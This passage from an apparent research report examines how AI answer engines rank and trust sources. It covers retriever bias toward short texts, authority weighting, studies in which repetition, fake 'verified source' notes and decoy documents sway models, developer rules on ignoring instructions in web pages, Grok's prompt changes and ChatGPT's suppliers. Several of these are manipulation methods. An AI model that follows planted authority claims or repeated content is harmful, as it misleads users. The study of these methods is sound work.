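The researchers suggest that retrievers favor short texts because each document gets a single embedding, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant part.

They then combined the shortcuts. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document, the decoy, gave the game's name twice and said it had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, but between sentences about a town in Nigeria. The best of eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in 8.0% of pairs, and the worst in 0.4%. Few real pages surround an answer with unrelated text, so these figures show how badly retrievers can fail on hard cases, not how often they fail on the web. When the researchers added a false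 answer to the decoy, the retrievers still scored it above the true document every time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered less accurately with the decoy than with no document.

A long, careful test report could rank below a vendor's short blurb in this way. Builders can reduce the problem by splitting pages into passages before encoding them, as the original RAG system did with Wikipedia. Google tells website owners that they don't need to split up their pages, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. It also says that no page length is ideal. The published experiments did not test Google's retriever, so they can't confirm or refute its claim about its systems.

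### Adding authority back

The bluntest way for a builder to add authority is a metadata filter, which labels each document, for example by web domain or type of publisher, and limits the search to documents with approved labels. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a curated collection is trustworthy but lacks answers to some questions, while the open web has material of uneven quality on almost anything.

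A boost is gentler. It leaves every document in the running and raises the scores of some. The simplest version adds authority to relevance:

$$\text{score} = \text{relevance} + b \times \text{authority}$$

The builder chooses *b*, which sets how much authority counts. Suppose page A matches the question slightly better than page B (relevance 0.82 versus 0.78), but B comes from a site with much more authority (0.9 versus 0.2).

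| *b* | Page A | Page B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 0.780 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.825 | A |
| 0.06 | 0.832 | 0.834 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.920 | 1.230 | B |

B overtakes A when *b* passes the gap in relevance divided by the gap in authority:

$$b^{*} = \frac{0.82 - 0.78}{0.9 - 0.2} \approx 0.057$$

If the model receives only the top page, raising *b* from 0.05 to 0.06 replaces its only source. The threshold is low because the pages are almost equally relevant, as the leading candidates for a question often are. If A led by 0.20 in relevance instead of 0.04, *b* would have to pass 0.29 to have the same effect.

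The formula gives the same result whether B is a laboratory's report or a vendor's paid article on a newspaper's site, provided both carry an authority of 0.9. So the source also depends on who assigns the authority scores, and on what basis. *MIRAGE* (2026), a research system for resisting misinformation, uses a table of trust values that its designers set by hand:

| Type of site | Trust |
|---|---|
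| Wikipedia and other reference works | 0.90 |
| .gov and .edu addresses | 0.80 |
| Major news, such as Reuters | 0.70 |
| .org addresses | 0.65 |
| .com addresses | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.40 |
| Forums | 0.20 |

These values are easy to inspect, but also to game. Anyone can register a .org address, so a vendor could raise its trust from 0.50 to 0.65 by buying a domain name. A volunteer who posts antivirus tests on a forum gets 0.20, however accurate the tests are. *MIRAGE* limits the effect of these values by multiplying trust by 0.5 and by not letting it override agreement among several sources. It applies the values to claims from retrieved pages, after its retriever has chosen those pages by similarity alone.

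A language model can also judge authority. *AuthorityBench* (2026) had models rerank retrieved documents by relevance, usefulness or the authority of the source, then passed the top few to the model writing the answer. Each method gave more accurate answers than no filtering, and authority gave the largest gain, even though the models judged it without considering the question. The comparison used the paper's own dataset, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary questions on the open web. The most accurate method it tested for judging authority, comparing sources in pairs, took too much computation to use while a user waits.

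A boost at the reranking stage also can't help a page that the retriever has missed. If the retriever selects 20 candidates by similarity alone and page B ranks twenty-first, the reranker never scores B, whatever the value of *b*. A builder who wants authority to count for such pages has to apply it during the first search or have the retriever select more candidates, which takes more time and computing power.

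## How language models choose between sources that disagree

The pages a language model receives often contradict each other, and some contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call both situations knowledge conflicts. In the antivirus example, the laboratory's report might rate Product A as poor while the vendor's paid article and a forum post both praise it. If the model receives all three, how much each one affects the answer depends on the model's own tendencies. Developers don't specify these tendencies as a list of weights, so researchers look for them by changing one detail of a prompt and seeing how the answer changes.

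### Early tests left out the publisher

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model two real web passages, one for each side, and recorded which side the answer took. Then they had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or made a passage less convincing. Passages won more often when a line was added at the top stating that the text was about the question. The researchers concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore the signs of credibility that people look for.

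The models in that study, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, are now old. Wan and colleagues also left out each page's web address and date, so the model could not identify the publisher unless the passage mentioned it. The experiment therefore tested whether models respond to text that looks credible, which is narrower than its conclusion suggests. Newer experiments add the source's name, which makes a large difference.

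### Invented facts from invented sources

The effect of a source's name is hard to measure with real news, because the model may remember the right answer or have learned something about that particular newspaper. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented facts and sources to avoid both problems.

They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset. For each one they made pairs of tables that were identical except for one value, such as a person's nationality or an organisation's headquarters. Both values were plausible, and neither was true, because the entity did not exist. This gave them 7,440 conflict pairs. They then invented sources of four kinds: government agencies ("Civil Registry of" a fictional place), local newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users with handles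 like @GrantedMortal7505.

They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. These came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model read the two tables and a question, and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter. They did this once without naming any sources and once with a source above each table, and took the difference:

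$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Here *SP* stands for source preference. In an invented example, a model gives answer A a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source, and 0.64 when table A is attributed to a civil registry and table B to a social media user. The *SP* for the registry is then 0.12. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the source. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

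All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models broadly agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured government over individuals.

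Within each kind of source, models favoured the more popular ones, such as newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect. Since the sources were fictional, the models could not have learned anything about their individual records, so a civil registry got its advantage from its name alone. This is source authority in the sense used earlier. It resembles TrustRank's rule of choosing institutions as seeds, except that nobody at the companies had to write this preference as a rule.

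Asking a chatbot which sources it trusts is a poor way to audit it, because its answer may not match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving it any tables. They made 15 comparisons for each of the 13 models, or 195 in total. In 139 cases the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases the model significantly preferred one source when it answered questions and the other when asked directly. Two of the larger models, for example, sided with younger people when resolving conflicts but rated older people as more credible. Wan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch, since models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with which passages influenced their answers.

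### Repetition can overturn the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether the ranking would hold if the less favoured side appeared more than once. They put a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| What the model read | Average change in preference, in points | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table twice, the agency's table once | 30.0 | Social media |
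| Matching tables from two different users, the agency's table once | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table with both users' names above it, the agency's table once | 6.2 | Government |

The change is measured against the same contest with one table on each side.

In the first arrangement, the table appears again with the same claim from the same user, so the model gets no new evidence. The repetition still made all 13 models favour the social media user over the government agency.

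In the second arrangement, two different users make the claim, instead of one user repeating it. If the models had been counting separate sources, two users should have influenced them much more than one user's repetition, but the difference was only about four points.

The third arrangement separates the two explanations by keeping the two witnesses from the second but printing their table only once. Most of the effect disappeared, and the models went back to favouring the government. They responded mainly to how many times the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people supported it. A careful reader would do roughly the reverse, since a second independent report adds some evidence, unlike a copy.

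Most models even favoured an unattributed table that appeared twice over an attributed one that appeared once. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so attribution does reduce it somewhat. People also tend to find a statement more accurate when they hear it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, though the cause may not be the same in models.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting word-for-word copies would solve the problem in their simple setting, but copies on the web are harder to spot because people reword them. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetitions across retrieved documents can override what a model learned in training, and that redundant documents can outweigh a more varied set. A vendor whose press release appears in slightly different words on ten websites could benefit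 in the same way, even if none of the sites had much authority.

### Asking models to ignore repetition, and training them to

The easiest remedy is to instruct the models to weigh their sources. Schuster and colleagues told them to work out which sources supported each answer and to assess their credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the government agency, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. It helped more against a repeated table than against two users who really agreed, which is appropriate because repeating a table adds no evidence.

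Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept one copy, the "teacher", fixed and trained the other, the "student". The teacher received a conflict with each table shown once and output its probabilities for A and B. The student received the same conflict in two versions, one identical to the teacher's and one with a table repeated.

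The loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, measured how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's. The first part, weighted at 20%, compared their answers when nothing was repeated. The second, weighted at 80%, compared the student's answer to the repeated version with the teacher's answer to the unrepeated one, which trained the student to answer as though the extra copy were absent. A final 200 training steps used only the first part, to help preserve the original preferences.

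The training examples involved only newspapers and individuals, but the researchers tested the student on government agencies and social media users. They also told it to consider credibility. In tests of a government source against a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The student kept most of its preference for the government source, which went from 29.6 points to 21.5. In tests of a government source against a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

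Those last figures show that this model's ranking was weak to begin with. It preferred a government agency to a social media user by only 3.4 points, and repeating a table had about ten times as large an effect. The training also only makes a model stick to the preferences it already has, whether or not they deserve to be kept.

The experiment differed considerably from a commercial answer engine. Models had to pick a letter and could not reason step by step or write that the sources disagreed. All were open models from older generations, most of them small, and they read English tables in which both answers were equally plausible. Schuster and colleagues relaxed one of these conditions by adding a third answer, "Can't be answered". When there were no sources, this answer was arguably correct, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although one gave it 59%. The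 ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models after the third answer was added.

### Real newspapers, journals and shops

Experiments with real names are messier but closer to what answer engines do. Models contain a good deal of information about real websites. *AuthorityBench* had small open models rank web domains by authority from the name alone. The best model's rankings, from Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Showing the models some text from each page usually made their rankings worse.

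*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products. For news, the models had to choose the story with the higher journalistic standards. The items in each pair had the same meaning but different source names, so any consistent choice had to come from the name. Several models had strong preferences, and larger models usually had stronger ones.

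These preferences depended on the subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, the models picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health and medicine, and 19% if they were about computer vision. A single score for a whole site would not vary by subject in this way. The models were less consistent when the same source appeared under different names. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that this reliance on the form of a name could help impersonators.

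The researchers then tested the models on real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. The models chose among the three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the names were shown. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, models chose the right-leaning articles more often. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect on the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

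In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article. All five models cited left-leaning articles more often. The gap between the two shares of citations ranged from 5.0 to 10.6 percentage points, and was 9.2 points for GPT-4o. At the widest gap, about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning articles and 45 to right-leaning ones.

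Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the imbalance, and swapping the names reversed it by about as much, so most of the effect came from the names rather than the text. This is consistent with how well GPT-4o could identify an article's political leaning, which it did correctly 64% of the time from the text alone and more than 99% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

Dai and colleagues put the same articles through six ordinary retrievers, which showed much smaller imbalances in both directions and changed little when the names were swapped. In this experiment, the outlet's name gained its influence after retrieval, when the model wrote the answer. An engine could therefore retrieve articles without favoring any outlet and still favor some outlets in its citations.

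Neither study can show whether the models favoured outlets for their politics or for their reputation. If the left-leaning outlets in the samples also had better reputations for accuracy, a model that weighted only reputation would produce the same pattern. Dai and colleagues found that simple instructions to be unbiased made the imbalance worse in nearly all cases. They advise against removing outlets' names altogether, because the names help models avoid unreliable sites. More elaborate instructions may work better. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found biases tied to outlets' known politics, and reduced them with automatically optimised prompts.

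### Preferred sites in live search

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested models in a setting closer to current products. Twelve models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Each model wrote its own queries, read up to ten results at a time and chose from them. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated the results so that each item appeared once in every position.

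Every model preferred some websites and avoided others, and they mostly agreed on which. Ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When it had no clear preference about either site, it did so 19% of the time.

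Some of this could reflect real differences between the items, such as fuller descriptions on the preferred sites. To check, the researchers swapped the site labels and left the text unchanged. In shopping, a preferred label raised the chance of selection by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Luna and by 38.5 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. For academic papers, the increase was about 14 points for both models.

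They also showed how training can produce such a preference. They invented names for online shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product in half of the examples, the models developed no preference. The models had correctly learned that this shop usually had the better product in their examples, but they kept favoring it when the products were equally good. A preference for established newspapers could arise in the same way from training that rewards accurate answers, though this experiment didn't test that.

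The shop's name mattered more when other information was missing. If a shopper asked for a low price and the results didn't mention one, models sometimes justified choosing a shop they preferred by assuming it was cheap. When the same suitable price was added to both products, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the shop had no bearing on price made almost no difference. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap did work, but it replaced one assumption with another.

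This could matter for answer engines that pass on very short extracts. A model that receives a headline and 200 characters of a test report has little to base its choice on except the site's name. But Song and colleagues did not test conflicting facts, and choosing a hotel is a different task from deciding which of two medical claims is true.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

The other kind of knowledge conflict is between a document and what the model learned in training. Following the document is often right, because answer engines search in order to correct information that is incomplete or out of date. Most experiments test only cases where the document is wrong, so they measure how readily a model accepts false information but not how often documents improve its answers.

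Misleading text in a prompt can make a model give wrong answers even about facts it seems to know well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt included misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong name, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Its answers were more likely to stay correct when it could also answer related questions about the same subject. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering often declined to answer when its related knowledge was patchy, while the standard models kept answering. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that models became noticeably overconfident even when only part of the retrieved text was misleading.

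A claim of authority can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", the answer was something else. The models answered in their own words, not by multiple choice. In seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers to the wrong one. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

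In the five open models, a hesitant note had the least effect and a "verified" one the most, which suggests that the models responded to a note's claimed authority as well as its presence. But the only evidence of verification was the word itself, which anyone can put on a web page.

Developers already train models not to agree with whatever a user tells them, but that training may not protect against false sources. In most of the models, the verified source changed more answers than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra also recorded how the open models' internal activity changed when a source endorsed an answer, then removed that pattern while the models were running. In three models, this cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the pattern associated with a user's claim cut it by 11 points at most. They haven't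 yet tested whether a model with the source pattern removed can still learn from correct sources.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise found that a false claim swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user only said they believed it. But when the user reported that a search tool had returned the claim, most models were swayed nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it.

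An academic citation may make some models less likely to trust a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or invented academic citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. Invented citations on true claims increased errors in all seven, by 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost 20 for GPT 5.4 mini. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors for both of those models and for Llama 3.1 8B. Both results would make sense if a citation made these three models more likely to reject a claim, whether true or false. Some suspicion was reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field from the claim.

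The journal's prestige made almost no difference in Khurana and colleagues' experiment, but the name of a medical journal made a very large difference in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The different tasks may explain this. The models in Khan's experiment had to choose between two papers and could use the journal's name to break the tie, while those in Khurana's had to accept or reject a single claim.

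## Who sets the rules about sources

Models can learn to favour a civil registry over a social media user without their developers writing that preference down. People and organisations set other rules about sources deliberately. AI developers instruct their models, search suppliers decide which pages a model can access, publishers can withhold their pages, users can ask for particular sites, and courts and regulators can overrule some of these choices.

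### What developers tell their models

A developer has two main ways to give a model written rules. It can train the model to follow a document describing how it should behave, or it can put instructions in the system prompt. Changing the system prompt is faster than training and can take only minutes.

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support (OpenAI, 2025). When a topic has several sides, the model should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when most reviewers praise Product A but the laboratory finds that it misses viruses. The instruction doesn't specify which should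 count for more, and it doesn't define a reliable source.

It is also only a default, which a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can replace. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

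The Model Spec uses "authority" in a different sense, to mean whose instructions the model should obey. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from a web page has no authority by default. The model should ignore a hidden line telling it to recommend Product A, whether the line is on a vendor's page or a government page. But the vendor can still influence the model by writing that Product A won a test, because the rule covers commands, not factual claims. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October edition clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits what the user wants. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least twice since then, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

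Anthropic separates commands from claims in much the same way. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that Claude should treat instructions inside search results as information. They add that it might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool while "showing appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Claude has to judge which websites those are. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, though they accept that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. A website owner therefore can't look up how Claude will regard the site, as they could with a fixed table of trust values like *MIRAGE*'s.

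System prompts could contain more specific rules, but companies keep many of them private. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers one version for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, which are the most likely to contain instructions about choosing websites.

Outsiders have recovered part of ChatGPT's prompt. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), the full study behind de Segonzac's figures, quotes an instruction from the GPT-5.3 version to cite "all the trustworthy sources that support a claim" and to order them by how well they support it. The quoted passage doesn't explain what makes a source trustworthy. The prompt is much more exact about copyright. ChatGPT may quote at most 25 words from a source other than song lyrics and, unless told otherwise, may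 paraphrase up to 200 words from each source. Neither limit applies to Reddit, so rules written for legal reasons could give a Reddit thread more room in an answer than a newspaper article.

In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan describes finding another hidden message in his conversations, labelled "sources_and_filters_prompt". He could see only the label because OpenAI removes the text before it reaches the browser. He noticed that ChatGPT had added the word "official" to its searches 17 times and concluded that the hidden prompt contained an instruction to look for official sources. That is possible, but the model could also have learned to do this in training.

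### What happened when xAI changed its prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, so outsiders can sometimes connect a change in the wording with a change in the answers. In February 2025, users found a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use those sources. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said the company reversed the change once people pointed it out. With one sentence, a single employee had removed a whole category of sources from a public product.

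xAI later gave Grok broader instructions about the media. In about May 2025 it warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, according to another Fortune (2025) report, it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views if they were substantiated.

The *New York Times* tested Grok before and after these changes. The Decoder reports that by 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. The test is good evidence that developers can change a commercial product's answers by rewriting its prompt. It can't isolate the effect of the rule about the media, because the instruction about political incorrectness alone could have moved the answers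 to the right. Instructions about sources can also backfire, as they sometimes did for Khan and colleagues.

A model can also treat someone as an authority without being told to. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but since xAI had made it, it looked for the company's view. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

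Publishing prompts helps outsiders only if the published copy is complete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed a prompt that included a sentence about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that the sentence did not appear in the history of the company's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested publishing each new prompt automatically.

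### Who supplies ChatGPT's pages

Instructions about trustworthy sources can only affect the pages that reach the model. ChatGPT gets its pages from several suppliers, and OpenAI's help page on web search doesn't explain how suppliers are chosen for a particular question.

Until 21 July 2026, the data that ChatGPT sent to browsers included a label naming the supplier of each result. For *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts through ChatGPT ten times each and recorded these labels in the 9,946 runs that succeeded. OpenAI has not documented the labels, and the descriptions in the last column are mostly RESONEO's inferences.

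| Label | Share as main supplier in Green's test | What it probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 88.1% | OpenAI's own index, with feeds from publishers and open repositories |
| Bright | 9.9% | Google results collected by Bright Data, a scraping company |
| Oxylabs | 1.7% | Google results collected by a rival scraping company, mainly news |
| SERP | 0.3% | Unclear, but it appears mostly with news |

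The main supplier changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts. Green measured the overlap in pages retrieved by two runs of the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.273 when the supplier stayed the same and 0.149 when it changed, a drop of about 45%. The overlap in websites was about 42% lower when the supplier changed.

The change of supplier may not explain the whole drop in overlap. Prompts about current events were more likely to use Bright, Oxylabs or SERP, and results for those prompts would probably change from run to run with any supplier. Even when the supplier stayed the same, most of the pages differed between runs.

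Green collected his data through Bright Data, whose name seems to appear in one of the labels. He warns that the results describe only the sessions he collected, not all ChatGPT users. On Mohanadasan's paid account, the proportions were almost reversed, with 558 results from Bright and 21 from Labrador.

RESONEO's measurements suggest that the difference comes mainly from the user's plan and mode. In July, free accounts in the fast mode got nearly all their results from Labrador, except for questions about live information such as last night's score, where about half came from Google. Paid accounts in the reasoning mode got most of their results from Google. RESONEO repeated the test in August, after OpenAI had given free users a reasoning mode too. According to de Segonzac in Search Engine Land, 74.7% of the results in the free reasoning mode came from Labrador and 3.1% from ordinary Google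 results. In the paid mode, 24.7% came from Labrador and 75.3% from Google. Two people could therefore ask the same question and get answers with a similar number of sources, but drawn from different parts of the web.

These percentages are approximate. In one set of RESONEO's July figures, Google supplies about 75% of the results in the paid reasoning mode, but in another it supplies at least 95% for every type of question. Since the labels disappeared, RESONEO has had to identify each result's supplier from the length and shape of its title and snippet, and it estimates that it gets about 98% right.

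The evidence that the Bright results come from Google is fairly convincing. RESONEO ran ChatGPT's queries on Google and Bing, and found one in three of the pages labeled Bright on Google's first page but only one in twenty on Bing. When a page was on Google, its title matched Google's version character for character nine times out of ten, including where Google had cut it short. Labrador doesn't seem to be Bing, because Bing cuts titles at 75 characters and about a quarter of Labrador's titles are longer. Some business customers may still get results from Bing. Jérôme Salomon of the software company Oncrawl saw a "bing" label on 93.7% of the results on one Team account in June, while RESONEO's own accounts showed none.

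If these inferences are right, Google influences many of the answers that ChatGPT gives to paying users. A newspaper section that Google has demoted may never reach ChatGPT's model, even though OpenAI has made no judgement about it. OpenAI's access to Google's results also depends on whether Google can stop other companies from scraping them. The labels disappeared two days after Google's complaint against SerpApi was dismissed, though RESONEO has no evidence that the events were connected.

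### What a licensing deal buys

OpenAI has signed content deals with many publishers. Mohanadasan first thought Labrador was a tier for these partners, open only to owners of national newspapers. He withdrew that claim after a reader in Italy with a free account saw the Labrador label on every publisher ChatGPT cited, including small Italian sites.

RESONEO also found no special tier for OpenAI's partners. Results from hundreds of outlets without a deal had the same format, length and freshness as results from partners. But these measurements show how ChatGPT presents an outlet's pages to the model, not how high it ranks them. To test for an effect on ranking, researchers would have to follow outlets before and after they signed and compare them with similar outlets that didn't. Neither Mohanadasan nor RESONEO did this, so their work can't rule out a ranking advantage.

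OpenAI has said it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. That seems to rule out selling publishers a better position in answers, but a publisher without a deal has no way to check.

A deal with OpenAI does appear to affect whether ChatGPT can find an article at all. Salomon says partners can send articles straight to OpenAI without waiting for a crawler. Reuters was the most common news site in RESONEO's ChatGPT data, with 120 appearances. When the researchers used OpenAI's API, ten requests aimed at Reuters returned nothing, and so did 47 searches that the model restricted to reuters.com. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT has a direct feed from Reuters that the API lacks. OpenAI also has real-time access to Reddit under a 2024 partnership, according to de Segonzac.

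Deals may also limit how much of an article ChatGPT can use. The API attaches a word limit to each result, which RESONEO found was 200 words for most of the web. The limit was 100 words for 11 domains, including *Le Monde*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico, all known to have deals. A third group, including the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and Bloomberg, had a limit of 25 words, but only some of its members had deals, and RESONEO could not explain this lower limit. This evidence suggests that signing a deal can leave a publisher with less space in an answer than an ordinary website gets. A publisher might want that, since readers have less reason to visit an article if the answer already summarizes it.

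### What publishers and users can control

Publishers can tell crawlers to stay out through a file on their website called robots.txt. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* describes separate controls for search and for training, and each has a cost:

| What the publisher does | What it achieves | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler | Keeps the page's content out of ChatGPT's summaries and snippets | The publisher loses citations and visitors, and the link and title may still appear in Atlas, OpenAI's browser |
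| Adds a "noindex" tag to the page | Keeps the link and title out as well | OpenAI's crawler must be able to visit the page to read the tag, and the usual form of the tag also removes the page from Google |
| Blocks GPTBot, the training crawler | Excludes the page from potential training | Future models may know less about the site |

The last drawback is speculative but could be significant. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT favours websites it learned about in training, so a publisher that keeps its work out of training might gradually lose that advantage.

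Salomon found that OpenAI had stored copies of pages carrying a noindex tag. OpenAI promises only not to show such a page's link and title, so storing a copy doesn't necessarily break that promise. But a publisher that wants OpenAI to keep no copy can't rely on the tag.

The researchers disagree about whether a site's own firewall matters. Mohanadasan thinks commercial scrapers visit websites on ChatGPT's behalf, and warns that a firewall that blocks them could remove a site from many users' answers. RESONEO thinks the scrapers mostly copy Google's results page. In that case the firewall would make little difference, because the scrapers would get the site's title and snippet from Google.

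Staying in also has drawbacks for publishers. Soon after ChatGPT's search launched, Columbia Journalism Review reported that it could misattribute or misrepresent their work. ChatGPT's own index gives the model a machine-written summary, about 1,100 characters long, of a news article, and RESONEO found that ChatGPT cited the article only about one time in eight.

A publisher that withdraws its work from an answer engine also affects its readers and competitors. If the antivirus laboratory blocks OpenAI's crawler to protect sales of its reports, the vendor's paid article stays available with less competition. The model may then give worse advice even if it follows its instructions about reliable sources perfectly, because the best source is missing.

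Users have fewer controls. When a result looks wrong, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to search again using a specific source, which works best for people who already know which sources are good. Users can also change which supplier the pages come from by switching to a reasoning mode or paying for a subscription, but ChatGPT no longer shows who the supplier is, even in the data behind the answer.

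Google lets users choose "preferred sources", which then appear more often among the top news stories in its search results. Publishers have responded by asking readers to pick them, and Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* includes a button for doing so. The setting lets readers overrule some of Google's judgement about news. But their choices reflect loyalty, and readers who choose only familiar outlets may see less of the reporting that would correct them.

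### The American order on search data

The US court that found Google had illegally maintained a monopoly tried to make it easier for other companies to build search engines with their own rankings, but it did not tell Google how to rank websites. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that Google receives about 90% of search queries and Bing about 6%. Google collects as much data on queries and clicks in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years. The commentary also cites a sample examined by the plaintiffs' expert, in which 93% of the queries appeared only on Google.

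The plaintiffs wanted Google to give rivals regular copies of the list of pages in its index, with information about each page's popularity and quality. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered a smaller remedy:

- Rivals can get the list only once, and without the popularity and quality signals.
- They can get some data on queries and clicks at least twice, up to a limit still to be set.
- They can't get the user data that Google uses to train the generative AI models behind its search features.

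Mehta reasoned that a single copy would help rivals build their own indexes faster and show them which sites Google visits often. The institute replies that the list gives only the date of Google's last visit, so a page crawled yesterday might be one that Google crawls every hour or twice a year. The institute also argues that finding web addresses is the cheap part of running an index, and that the scale of Google's data gives it a much larger advantage in deciding which pages to visit and when.

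The order therefore gives a new answer engine a list of pages but not Google's quality scores for them. Without the scores, a small company will find it harder to tell the antivirus laboratory from a convincing imitation. But if every rival had received them, Google's mistakes about particular sites could have spread to products that now rate sites independently.

### Paid articles and fair ranking in Europe

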